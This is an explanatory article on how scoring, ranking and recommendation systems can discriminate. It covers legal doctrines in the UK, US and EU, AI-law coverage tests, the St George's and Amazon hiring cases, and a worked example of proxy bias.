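# Discrimination by AI systems that score, rank and recommend: how historical data carries bias, and how it is detected and prevented

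## What does it mean for an AI system to discriminate?

An AI system discriminates when it sorts people in a way that leaves some of them unfairly worse off, either because of a trait such as race, sex, age or disability, or through a rule that disadvantages people who share such a trait more than others. Lawyers and researchers usually call this algorithmic discrimination. Companies can use such systems to pick job applicants and set interest rates on loans, and public bodies can use them to direct police patrols or decide who is eligible for housing assistance. The purpose of these systems is to sort people, so treating two people differently is not objectionable in itself. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, therefore uses "discrimination" only for objectionable or illegal sorting and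 calls the neutral kind "differentiation".

### From past cases to a decision

Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past examples instead of following rules that an expert wrote. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses the example of a spam filter. People mark many e-mails as "spam" or "non-spam", and the computer looks for features that tend to occur with each mark, such as a phrase about millions of dollars or a particular sending address. The mark is the *label*, the recorded outcome that the system has to predict. The facts about each message are the *inputs*. The correlations make up the *model*, which the filter can then apply to unmarked messages.

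Hiring software can work the same way. Suppose an employer has 5,000 old applications. The inputs might be years of experience, qualifications and postcode, and the label might be whether the employer hired the person. Training on these records produces a formula that takes a new applicant's inputs and returns a score, say 0.72. The score estimates, from past decisions, how likely this employer would have been to hire someone with those inputs. People can easily mistake it for an estimate of how well the person would do the job, which would need a different label.

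*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that these systems involve two algorithms, which people often fail to distinguish. The "trainer" builds a formula from old records. The "screener" is that formula, which scores the applicants. Human choices enter mainly through the trainer, because someone has to pick the records, the inputs and the outcome to predict. For example, someone must decide before any learning starts whether a good employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late.

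There are two common ways to turn a score into a decision. One is a threshold, where the model gives a probability and someone chooses the cut-off that turns it into a yes or a no. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, treat this choice as a separate step after training. The applicant above, who scored 0.72, gets an interview if the cut-off is 0.70 but not if it is 0.75, even though the model is the same. The other way is a ranking, where the employer sorts everyone by score and interviews the top twenty. The result then depends on who else applied, so a score of 0.72 may be enough when there are few applicants but far too low when there are many.

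Systems of this kind do three sorts of work that will come up again and again:

- *Classification* puts a case into a category. The spam filter does this.
- *Recommendation* selects what a person gets to see, as when a streaming service suggests films on the basis of earlier viewing.
- *Prioritisation* settles who comes first when there is not enough time or money for everyone. A benefits office with more files than inspectors, for example, may check the files with the highest risk scores first.

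The last of these can harm people even though nobody in the queue is refused. The person at the top of a fraud list gets investigated, and the person at the bottom of a list for job-search support may get very little. A system can also discriminate without learning anything. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) includes programs that only apply fixed, hand-written rules, because those can misclassify people too.

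### Three things people call bias

Every useful model is biased in a trivial sense. Autocorrect, for example, has to favour "the" over "teh" to work. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a weighted die. A gambler who slips one into a game is cheating, but students who use one are being clever if their teacher has openly challenged them to roll as many sixes as possible. Disputes about AI and discrimination concern three other meanings of bias, and switching between them causes much confusion.

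Statistical error is a mismatch between a result and the reality it is supposed to describe. *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (Ruzicka, Gomez et al., 2025) gives the example of the *Literary Digest* poll before the US presidential election of 1936. The magazine drew its sample from subscriber lists and telephone directories when telephones were a luxury. The poll was badly biased, although it did not discriminate against anyone. It gave Alfred Landon 57% of the vote, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%.

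A disparity is an unequal outcome between groups. If an employer interviews 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants, the *selection rates* are 30% and 20%, and the gap between them is a disparity. These rates alone don't show what caused the gap. Kleinberg and colleagues list several possible causes: the screener may use sex directly, the outcome it predicts may itself disadvantage women, or the inputs may be poorly chosen. The cause may also lie outside the system. For example, pupils from schools with fewer resources may have weaker college applications on average, in which case even a perfectly accurate model will score them lower on average.

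Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion that depends on which trait is involved, how the trait is connected to the outcome, and often whether the organisation has a good enough reason for what it did. Error, disparity and unlawful discrimination do not imply one another. A credit model that overstates everybody's risk by the same amount makes an error but creates no disparity. An employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman breaks the law even if the firm selects men and women at the same overall rate. A smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's has both an error and a disparity, but whether it breaks any law depends on what its owner uses it for.

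A model can correctly describe an unequal world, so Emory and Grossman's claim that discriminatory bias is always statistical bias as well seems too strong. *Historical bias* is bias that a model learns because its data faithfully records an unequal or discriminatory past. Suresh and Guttag stress that it can arise even when measurement and sampling are perfect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives "social bias", "life bias" and "structural bias" as other names for it.

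### Direct and indirect discrimination

A *protected characteristic* is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* has nine: race, sex, sexual orientation, age, disability, religion or belief, gender reassignment, being pregnant or a new mother, and being married or in a civil partnership. The American list comes from several statutes, and UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration Part 2* (2025) gives it as race, colour, sex, religion, national origin, age, disability, genetic history and military service. Neither list includes poverty. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that a system may sort people into new categories that don't correlate with any protected characteristic, and that most discrimination statutes will not cover this, however unfair the result.

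*Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A company does this if it will only hire men as software developers, or if its program takes points off applicants for being women. Under section 13 of the Equality Act, an employer can justify such treatment only where the characteristic is age, so the company could not defend the deduction under that section by showing that it made the predictions more accurate. The nearest American term is *disparate treatment*, but Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines that as intentional harm, whereas the British test is whether the treatment was "because of" the characteristic, and its wording does not mention intention.

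*Indirect discrimination* concerns rules that are the same for everyone. Under section 19 of the Act, a rule is discriminatory if it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, puts the person complaining at that disadvantage, and is not "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". European Union law also uses the terms direct and indirect discrimination. Americans call indirect discrimination *disparate impact*.

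The American doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), and much of the later argument about software repeats the facts of that case. Duke Power ran a generating station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it openly kept Black workers in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments. When the company stopped doing this, it began requiring a high school diploma to move out of the labour department. The rule did not mention race. But in the 1960 census 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, against 12% of Black men, so a Black man was about a third as likely to meet it.

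The diploma apparently had little to do with the work. White employees without diplomas, hired before the requirement existed, continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions. The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the rule, and the company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish school. The Court did not dispute any of this, but held that good intentions did not make the requirement lawful, because Congress had also outlawed practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The justices attributed the gap to the inferior education that Black pupils in the state had long received in segregated schools. A neutral rule could extend the effects of that discrimination to the power station even if no one there intended it.

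A statistical gap between groups is not enough to decide a disparate-impact case. The Congressional Research Service explains the steps with a hypothetical stockroom owner who hires only people at least six feet tall. Applicants must first show that the height rule causes far more women than men to be excluded. The owner must then justify the rule, perhaps by showing that workers have to reach the top shelves. The applicants can still win if they prove that another policy, such as buying step stools, would meet the same need with less harm. Lawyers call such a policy a *less discriminatory alternative*. The idea matters a great deal for software because a developer can often build a second model as easily as the first.

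The disparate impact doctrine is being challenged in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that employment law's version of it may be unconstitutional. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* reports that the opinion leaves the statute unchanged and that private plaintiffs can still sue. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the department has misread both the statute and the standard of proof, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

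### What changes when software decides

A hiring model that gives weight to a diploma applies much the same rule as Duke Power did, but to more people and in a way that is harder to see.

Recruiters have different prejudices, so an applicant who does badly with one may do well with another, but a model applies the same formula to every applicant. If the *developer*, the organisation that builds the system, sells it to many *deployers*, the organisations that use it on people, the same flaw can disadvantage an applicant at one employer after another. Xenidis counts the speed and scale of AI systems among the main reasons for concern, because they can spread discrimination through a whole system before anyone notices. Keeping a human in the process does not automatically prevent this. A bank employee who makes the final decision on a loan may still approve whatever the computer recommends,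 a habit that researchers call automation bias.

The workers at Duke Power at least knew they needed a diploma. Someone whom a model rejects usually doesn't know which inputs counted against them, and with a complex model the deployer may not know either. In the Netherlands, an algorithm that predicted fraud among recipients of childcare benefits caused a national scandal in 2021. Xenidis notes how hard it was for the people it wrongly flagged to learn why, let alone challenge the decision. In France, civil society organisations filed a freedom of information request about the system that assigns risk scores to families on benefits. The agency released a redacted list of the variables and the source code of former models, but not the code of the current one.

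Kleinberg and colleagues think that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. They observe that people are poor witnesses to their own decisions, because some lie and many don't know why they preferred one candidate to another. Reading a model's code may not explain its decisions either, since the only sure way to know what a program will do is to run it. But an investigator can run the model and test it in ways a court could never test a recruiter. She can take a rejected application, change one input, and see whether the score changes, and she can do this for ten thousand applications in an afternoon. She can also look up exactly which outcome the developer trained the model to predict.

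Kleinberg and colleagues may well be right about an investigator who has the model and the data. The Dutch parents had neither, and the French groups got only part of what they asked for. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the advantage is not automatic, and they want the law to require organisations to store every component of these systems, including the training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. Without these safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is when people decide.

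## Which features count as treating users differently?

Much of the sorting that software does is harmless. Looking at single features instead of whole products helps identify the sorting that could do harm. A *feature* is one function of a product, such as a search ranking, a fraud check or a discount. A job site may have dozens of features, but only a few can seriously harm anyone.

Features can do at least six things to a person:

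| What the feature does | Example | How someone can lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Grants or refuses something | Automatic loan approval | The lender turns them down |
| Puts people in an order | A ranking of job applicants | The recruiter stops reading before reaching them |
| Decides who gets checked first | A list of benefit claims to inspect | An inspector investigates an honest claimant |
| Chooses which opportunities someone sees | Targeted job adverts | They never hear about the vacancy |
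| Sets a price | An insurance quote | They pay more for the same cover |
| Works better for some people than others | Speech recognition | The software keeps mishearing them |

Refusals are the easiest form of different treatment to notice, because the person is told no. Someone who is never shown a vacancy doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The person who loses out is often not the user. For example, a recruiter uses a ranking of applicants who may not know it exists.

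### Three kinds of harm

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022), a set of rules for the company's own product teams, divides unfairness into three kinds:

- *Quality of service* concerns products that work worse for some groups, where Microsoft could fix the problem by building them differently.
- *Allocation* concerns systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, health care, housing, insurance or social welfare.
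- *Stereotyping* concerns systems that describe or depict people, and includes outputs that demean a group or erase it. A chart by a US think tank, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making*, gives the example of an AI tool that produces only men for "CEO" and only women for "teacher".

Teams had to set different targets for each kind. For quality of service, they documented any minimum level of performance for every group and the largest acceptable gap between groups. For allocation, they set only the largest acceptable gap. This makes sense because a lender can't aim to approve everybody in the way that developers can aim to make a speech recogniser work well for everybody. The rules contain no numerical target for stereotyping, and Microsoft acknowledged that methods for reducing it were less advanced.

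The same fault can be a different kind of problem depending on how the software is used. Suppose speech software mishears people with a Glasgow accent more often than others. In a dictation app, this is a quality problem because those users have to correct more words. If an employer feeds the transcripts into a program that scores job interviews, the same errors can lead to someone being turned down for a job. A developer therefore can't classify a component without knowing how others will use its output.

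Microsoft has since "re-engineered" its Standard, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The Standard now has one chapter for developing AI and another for deploying it. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, and others only in particular scenarios, such as when a system acts as an agent. The 2022 text is still a good way to sort harms, but it does not describe the company's current rules.

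### Which systems the AI laws cover

Ordinary discrimination law can apply to a decision whether or not software helped make it. Newer AI laws add duties, and each law has its own test for which systems its duties apply to.

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act names eight broad areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and lists the particular uses within each area that count as "high-risk". The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It includes systems that decide who gets into a school, recruit or manage workers, evaluate who is eligible for essential public benefits, score people's creditworthiness, and set prices for life and health insurance. High-risk systems are legal, but they have to meet extra requirements, which for these uses begin in December 2027. Whether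 a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its developer intends, so the developer has to classify it before selling it.

A system on the list can still escape the high-risk category if it only does a minor task. The Act accepts four kinds:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
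- preparing material for an assessment that comes later

Software that sorts school applications by the year group a child is applying for does a narrow procedural task. If it also scores the applications, or marks some documents as "less useful", it probably doesn't qualify for the exception, because it is then evaluating them. Developers decide for themselves whether the exception applies, but they must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission tried and failed to remove the registration duty this year, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reports.

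The exception is never available to a system that profiles people. *Profiling* means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement. The European Commission gives the example of software that checks a company's hiring decisions for departures from its usual pattern, which could count as a minor task. But if the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them, and the exception no longer applies. Most systems that score people evaluate them from personal data, so the profiling rule should exclude nearly all of them from the exception.

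The guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces an earlier AI law and takes effect in January 2027, covers technology that processes personal data and that a business uses to "materially influence" a "consequential decision". A decision is consequential if it affects someone's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output materially influences the decision if it is more than a trivial factor and also affects the outcome. The bill lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways an output can influence a decision, so a system can be covered without making the final choice.

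The long list of exclusions includes advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search, content moderation, fraud prevention, and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review.

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology are narrower. They apply only where the technology "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, and they do not cover insurance or essential government services, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Another law firm, ZwillGen, notes that the regulations also exclude systems whose outputs get meaningful human review.

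The same hiring software can therefore be treated differently in the EU, California and Colorado. Suppose it scores applicants, and a recruiter reads every CV beside its score and sometimes overrules the software. In the EU the system is high-risk because its purpose is to evaluate candidates. In California it is probably outside the rules. In Colorado it is probably covered because the scores affect who gets an interview, although ZwillGen thinks a business might argue otherwise if the recruiter judges every case independently.

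### Why "it only advises" is a weak defence

A developer may say that its product gives advice and the customer makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, said this to a woman whose case led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and wanted it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to reveal which facts went into the calculation or how much each one counted, saying these were trade secrets.

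The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, but it was unclear whether a number that the agency sends to a bank is a "decision".

The CJEU held that producing a consumer's credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A German court had found that when the score was too low, the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases". The GDPR prohibits such automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

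The judges also considered what would happen if they treated the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision. OQ would have had a right to an explanation but no way to obtain it. The agency would not have to explain the score, because on this view it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it, because banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

The ruling depends on how much the lender relies on the score in practice, which a developer can't change by printing "for information only" on the report. If banks regularly approved people with low scores after looking at their finances, the result might be different.

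The same problem arises with rankings. If 500 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 480 before the recruiter chooses anyone. The European Commission describes something similar with background checks. An employer's staff may formally review every applicant, yet people whom the software flags as "high risk" can drop out before anyone opens their file. The Commission holds that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a developer can't avoid the high-risk category by requiring someone to check the output. The developer also can't avoid it by splitting the system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission treats modules that together influence a decision about a person as one system.

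A program that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions without analysing the claim leaves the assessment to her, so the Commission would accept it as preparation. A program that recommends refusing the claim would not count as preparation, even if the officer has to confirm the refusal.

### Personalised prices

Personalised pricing means charging people different prices for the same thing because of information about them. An air fare that rises for everyone as the plane fills up is not personalised. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that companies could use details such as a shopper's location and browsing history to set individual prices. The staff did not show whether any protected group pays more as a result.

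The Future of Privacy Forum lists raising online prices because someone belongs to a protected class as an illegal practice. It lists discounts based on "ethnic affinity" as typically legal but seemingly unfair. The difference between the two looks small. If a shop charges £20 and takes £2 off for customers it believes belong to one ethnic group, everyone else pays £2 more because of their ethnicity. The Forum warns that the legality of some of its examples may differ under another legal system, and a British court might well call such a discount direct discrimination.

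The AI laws mostly don't cover shop prices. The EU's high-risk list mentions pricing only for life and health insurance. Colorado's law covers individual prices and terms only where they are likely to limit, delay or effectively deny someone's access to one of the seven areas, or otherwise fundamentally alter that access. This could include a mortgage rate that puts a home out of reach, but not a higher price for a pair of shoes.

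A law New York passed in 2025 requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Customers who read the notice still don't learn what anyone else paid, which they would need to know to suspect discrimination.

### Eight features

The table applies the European and Colorado tests to eight features. California's answer depends mostly on how much a human does in each case.

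| Feature | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | High-risk | Covered |
| CV summariser | Depends on whether it evaluates | Usually excluded |
| Fraud queue for benefit claims | Unclear | Probably excluded |
| Emergency triage score | High-risk | Probably covered |
| Loan offer to a consumer | High-risk if it uses a credit score | Covered |
| Job feed | Probably high-risk | Unclear |
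| Film recommender | Not covered | Excluded |
| Personalised shop discount | Not covered | Not covered |

The CV ranker is the easiest case. The European Commission describes a tool that compares CVs with a job description and lists the "top 5 candidates". Although recruiters can override the tool, the Commission classifies it as high-risk, partly because it could rank women or disabled candidates lower.

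A CV summariser can affect applicants in almost the same way as a ranker without giving anyone a score. Converting files into one format or sorting degrees into standard categories is preparation, but a summary has to leave something out. Suppose the software shortens an applicant's CV to five lines, keeping "two-year gap in employment" but dropping the explanation that she was caring for a parent. A recruiter who reads only those five lines may decide differently than one who sees the explanation. In Europe, a tool is high-risk if its summaries assess how well a person fits the job. Colorado excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise information for human review. A summariser that never scores anyone may therefore stay outside the law while influencing who gets hired, and it should get the same testing as a ranker.

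The fraud queue is risky, yet these laws may well not cover it. It determines whose claim an inspector opens first, not who is eligible, so a developer could argue that it falls outside the European entry on eligibility for benefits. One could counter that it evaluates claimants, and that an investigation can end with the agency stopping their payments. Colorado covers public benefits but excludes technology for fraud prevention, and California does not cover government benefits. This is the kind of feature that caused the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. An honest family at the top of the queue may face months of questions even if the inspector clears them.

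A triage score also creates a queue, but people want to be near the top of this one. The European list includes sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. Health care is one of Colorado's seven areas, and a score that determines who sees a doctor first seems to affect access to it. A score for a routine waiting list is harder to place under the European list, because the patients are already eligible for treatment and the software only changes how long they wait. A long enough wait can still do as much damage as a refusal.

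Coverage of a loan offer depends on who is borrowing and whether the bank makes an offer at all. The European list includes software that scores individuals' creditworthiness. According to the European Commission, it does not include scoring for a company loan, even when the bank also assesses the owner personally backing it. Colorado covers lending decisions but excludes marketing. A bank that never shows certain customers its best credit card may therefore avoid a law that would apply if its software rejected their applications.

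The job feed has a similar problem. The Commission classes software that employment agencies use to suggest vacancies to jobseekers as high-risk, along with most targeted job adverts, because both affect who finds out about work. It doesn't include adverts that depend only on the website where they appear, since anyone who visits the site can see them. Colorado's bill doesn't clearly settle whether a job feed is covered. A job site could argue that its feed is search or advertising, both of which are excluded, and a jobseeker could argue that the feed controls access to an employment opportunity.

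A film recommender is outside both laws, and for viewers that seems right. The worst likely result is a film they don't enjoy, or what the Future of Privacy Forum calls a "narrowing of choice". The service can still be unfair, for example if its recommendations are much worse for people who watch films in Bengali. Microsoft told its teams to measure this kind of quality problem. Film-makers may also have more at stake than viewers, because the ranking affects who sees their work. The Commission does treat a platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for customers as high-risk. Its software may be very similar to a film recommender's, but it ranks people who need the work.

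Personalised discounts are the most likely to go unnoticed. Each one involves little money, and ordinary purchases aren't considered important enough to be covered by either law. But a supermarket may make thousands of these offers a day, and a family that always gets the worse ones could lose a significant amount over several years. The shop may still be breaking ordinary discrimination law, but enforcing that law depends on someone finding out what the shop did.

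### Judging a new feature

How seriously to take a feature usually depends on what is at stake, who could end up worse off, whether the output changes what happens, and whether the person affected can tell.

A website for rented homes might start predicting which enquiries each landlord is likely to answer and put those at the top of the landlord's inbox. The company sees this as a convenience for landlords, but it can affect whether the people enquiring get a home. Private renting is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but it is one of Colorado's seven areas and was one of the areas in Microsoft's allocation rules, so a developer who checked only the European list would miss the problem.

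Applicants whom landlords have tended to ignore in the past, perhaps because of a foreign-sounding name, can be worse off when software orders the messages landlords receive. The order hardly matters if landlords answer every message, but if they read ten and then let the flat, the software has largely chosen who gets a viewing.

People whose enquiries go unanswered on a rental site can't tell whether the landlord was busy or the site put their message on page four. The site records every message's position and every reply, so it could check whether some groups' messages keep ending up at the bottom.

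## How do records of past decisions teach a model to discriminate?

The rental site would train its software on past enquiries to predict which new ones landlords will answer. Each past enquiry would be labelled by whether the landlord replied, which is a human decision. Labels such as "hired" in an employer's files or "invited to interview" in a university's also record human decisions. A model trained on such labels predicts what those people would have decided. If they treated some groups worse, a model that predicts their decisions accurately will do the same, even if its developer never intended it.

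### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to sort applications because reading them was time-consuming. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he also hoped it would treat applicants more consistently than the staff did. About 2,000 people applied each year. The school interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70% of those interviewed, so most rejected applicants never had an interview.

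Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded applications, then wrote rules to give the same results. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that he kept changing the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. Franglen adjusted the rules by hand, and a machine learning algorithm does much the same thing automatically when it changes a formula until the outputs match past decisions.

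The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". It apparently took their sex straight from the form. Applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name alone, and women lost an average of three points because of their sex.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in November 1986. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) describes walking past an office where a junior administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as a white man, which gave a score of 19, and then changed the applicant to a non-white woman, which raised it to 37. Lower scores were better, so the same applicant would have been interviewed as a white man but rejected as a non-white woman. The 18-point gap equals the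 sum of the two penalties.

Evans had already raised the problem in 1984, and his manager had told him to keep it confidential. A senior committee had also reviewed and approved the program. IEEE Spectrum reports that when an internal review noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. When Collier told him the program was illegal, Franglen said that it used to be worse.

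Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality. In February 1988, the commission published its finding that the school was guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. About 40 of them would have received an offer if they had done as well at interview as everyone else. The commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school. The school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures, according to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), the record of a parliamentary answer. The school also offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

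The commission recommended that everyone who uses a program to select applicants find out what is in it, and that no one person have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted the application form to ask about racial origin, because a school can't tell whether it accepts too few people from a group without knowing how many of them applied.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only copied what the selectors were already doing. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Other schools may have been just as biased or worse, but they had no program for anyone to examine. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a later study of 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990, found that applicants from ethnic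 minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, even after accounting for education and some other factors. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the names.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a more recent example, but there is less public evidence for it. Most of that evidence comes from a Reuters article, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relies on five anonymous sources who knew the project.

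An Amazon team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh reportedly built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models used about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. The tool gave each new candidate between one and five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that it was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

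Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but it could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random.

Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems and said only that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) presents Amazon's statement as a denial that recruiters looked at the recommendations, while Dastin notes that Amazon did not dispute this. Amazon's statement and the sources' account could both be true if Amazon doesn't count looking at a ranking as evaluating candidates.

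The article also doesn't specify what label the models learned to predict. If it was "hired", the tool worked much as the program at St George's did. But the tool may have searched for CVs that resembled the old ones, which is how Goodman explains it in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. In that case, women could have lost out just because few of them were in the records, even if no recruiter had treated a woman unfairly.

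### Why deleting the protected characteristic does not help much

The word "women's" is a *proxy*, an input that carries information about a protected characteristic. Surnames and postcodes can be proxies too. If past managers preferred men, any input that helps a model predict an applicant's sex also helps it predict the managers' decisions.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B applied for jobs, and half of each group was qualified. The managers hired 80% of the qualified As, 40% of the qualified Bs and nobody who was unqualified, for a total of 400 As and 200 Bs. The employer now deletes the column that records each person's group and trains a model on these decisions. The two remaining inputs are whether the person is qualified and a marker, perhaps a hobby, that has nothing to do with the job but matches their group 90% of the time.

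The qualified applicants look like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Hired in the past | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-marker | 450 | 50 | 380 | 0.76 |
| B-marker | 50 | 450 | 220 | 0.44 |

Among qualified people with the A-marker, the managers hired 360 of the 450 As (80%) and 20 of the 50 Bs (40%). That is 380 out of 500, so the model gives every qualified person with the A-marker a score of 0.76. The same calculation gives 0.44 for qualified people with the B-marker. Unqualified people score 0.

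If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, every qualified person with the A-marker gets an interview and nobody with the B-marker does. As a result, 90% of the qualified As are interviewed, but only 10% of the qualified Bs. The new system favours As by nine to one, up from two to one under the managers.

The gap grows because the cut-off rejects everyone with the B-marker, whereas the managers turned down most qualified Bs but still hired 200 of them. A cut-off of 0.4 would have let every qualified person through, so changing that one number can create or remove the whole disparity. Ranking does not solve the problem either. If the employer wants 600 people, as before, it takes all 500 with the A-marker and then picks 100 at random from the qualified people with the B-marker. On average, that gives 460 As and 140 Bs, a ratio of more than three to one.

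With the group column, qualified As would have scored 0.8 and qualified Bs 0.4, and the same cut-off would have excluded every B. Deleting the column therefore helped, but going from none to 10% is a poor result for a measure that sounds like a complete solution.

Deleting the marker as well would work in this example, because there is only one and we know which it is. Every qualified person would then score 0.6 and pass. But a real set of CVs may contain thousands of possible inputs, and weak proxies can combine into a strong one. If nine inputs each match a person's group only 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of the nine will identify the group about 90% of the time, as well as the marker did. A developer who looked at each input separately might see nothing worth deleting.

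Researchers call leaving out protected characteristics "fairness through unawareness". Xiang (2022) reports that machine learning specialists widely consider it naive, and that removing close proxies as well does little to prevent bias. Cofone similarly argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that blocking protected information rarely protects anyone, because other information takes its place. The idea still appeals to lawmakers. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development once proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected characteristics nor close proxies, but it dropped the language about algorithms from the final rule.

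The usual accuracy tests will not reveal the problem. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, point out that these tests assume the labels are true. With the 0.5 cut-off, the model matches the managers' decisions for 83% of the 2,000 applicants, while a rule that selected every qualified person would match them for only 80%. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would pick the discriminatory model, even though it rejects half of the qualified applicants and the rule rejects none.

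Collecting more records does not help either. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer who trains a model on human ratings of job candidates and finds that it rarely predicts that women are suitable. He adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the same kind of people gave the new ratings. In the example above, records of a million applicants would still produce scores of 0.76 and 0.44.

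### Barocas and Selbst's five routes

Copying prejudiced decisions is one of several ways in which data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of records, can discriminate without anyone intending it. The standard account is Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), which legal scholars such as Kim and Eisler (2026) still cite. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared for the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the two authors summarised their argument. It describes five routes:

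- *The outcome.* Some definitions of a "good employee" disadvantage a group more than others.
- *The labels.* If an employer has always rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model can learn to do so too. Managers who underrate their disabled staff also leave records in which disabled people appear to do worse work.
- *The sample.* The records may include few people from some groups. If a handful of older employees excel at a job but have different backgrounds from the many younger ones who also do well, the model will mostly learn to value the younger ones' backgrounds.
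- *The level of detail.* Inputs that work for most people may be too crude for others. The reputation of someone's university can be a poor guide to their skills, and people from some protected groups are less likely to have attended a famous one. Employers may keep relying on it anyway because it costs them nothing.
- *Proxies.* An input can be useful for the job and still be closely tied to a protected characteristic. A company called Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of which employees would leave. Because neighbourhoods are often racially segregated, that distance could also be highly correlated with race, so Evolv stopped using it.

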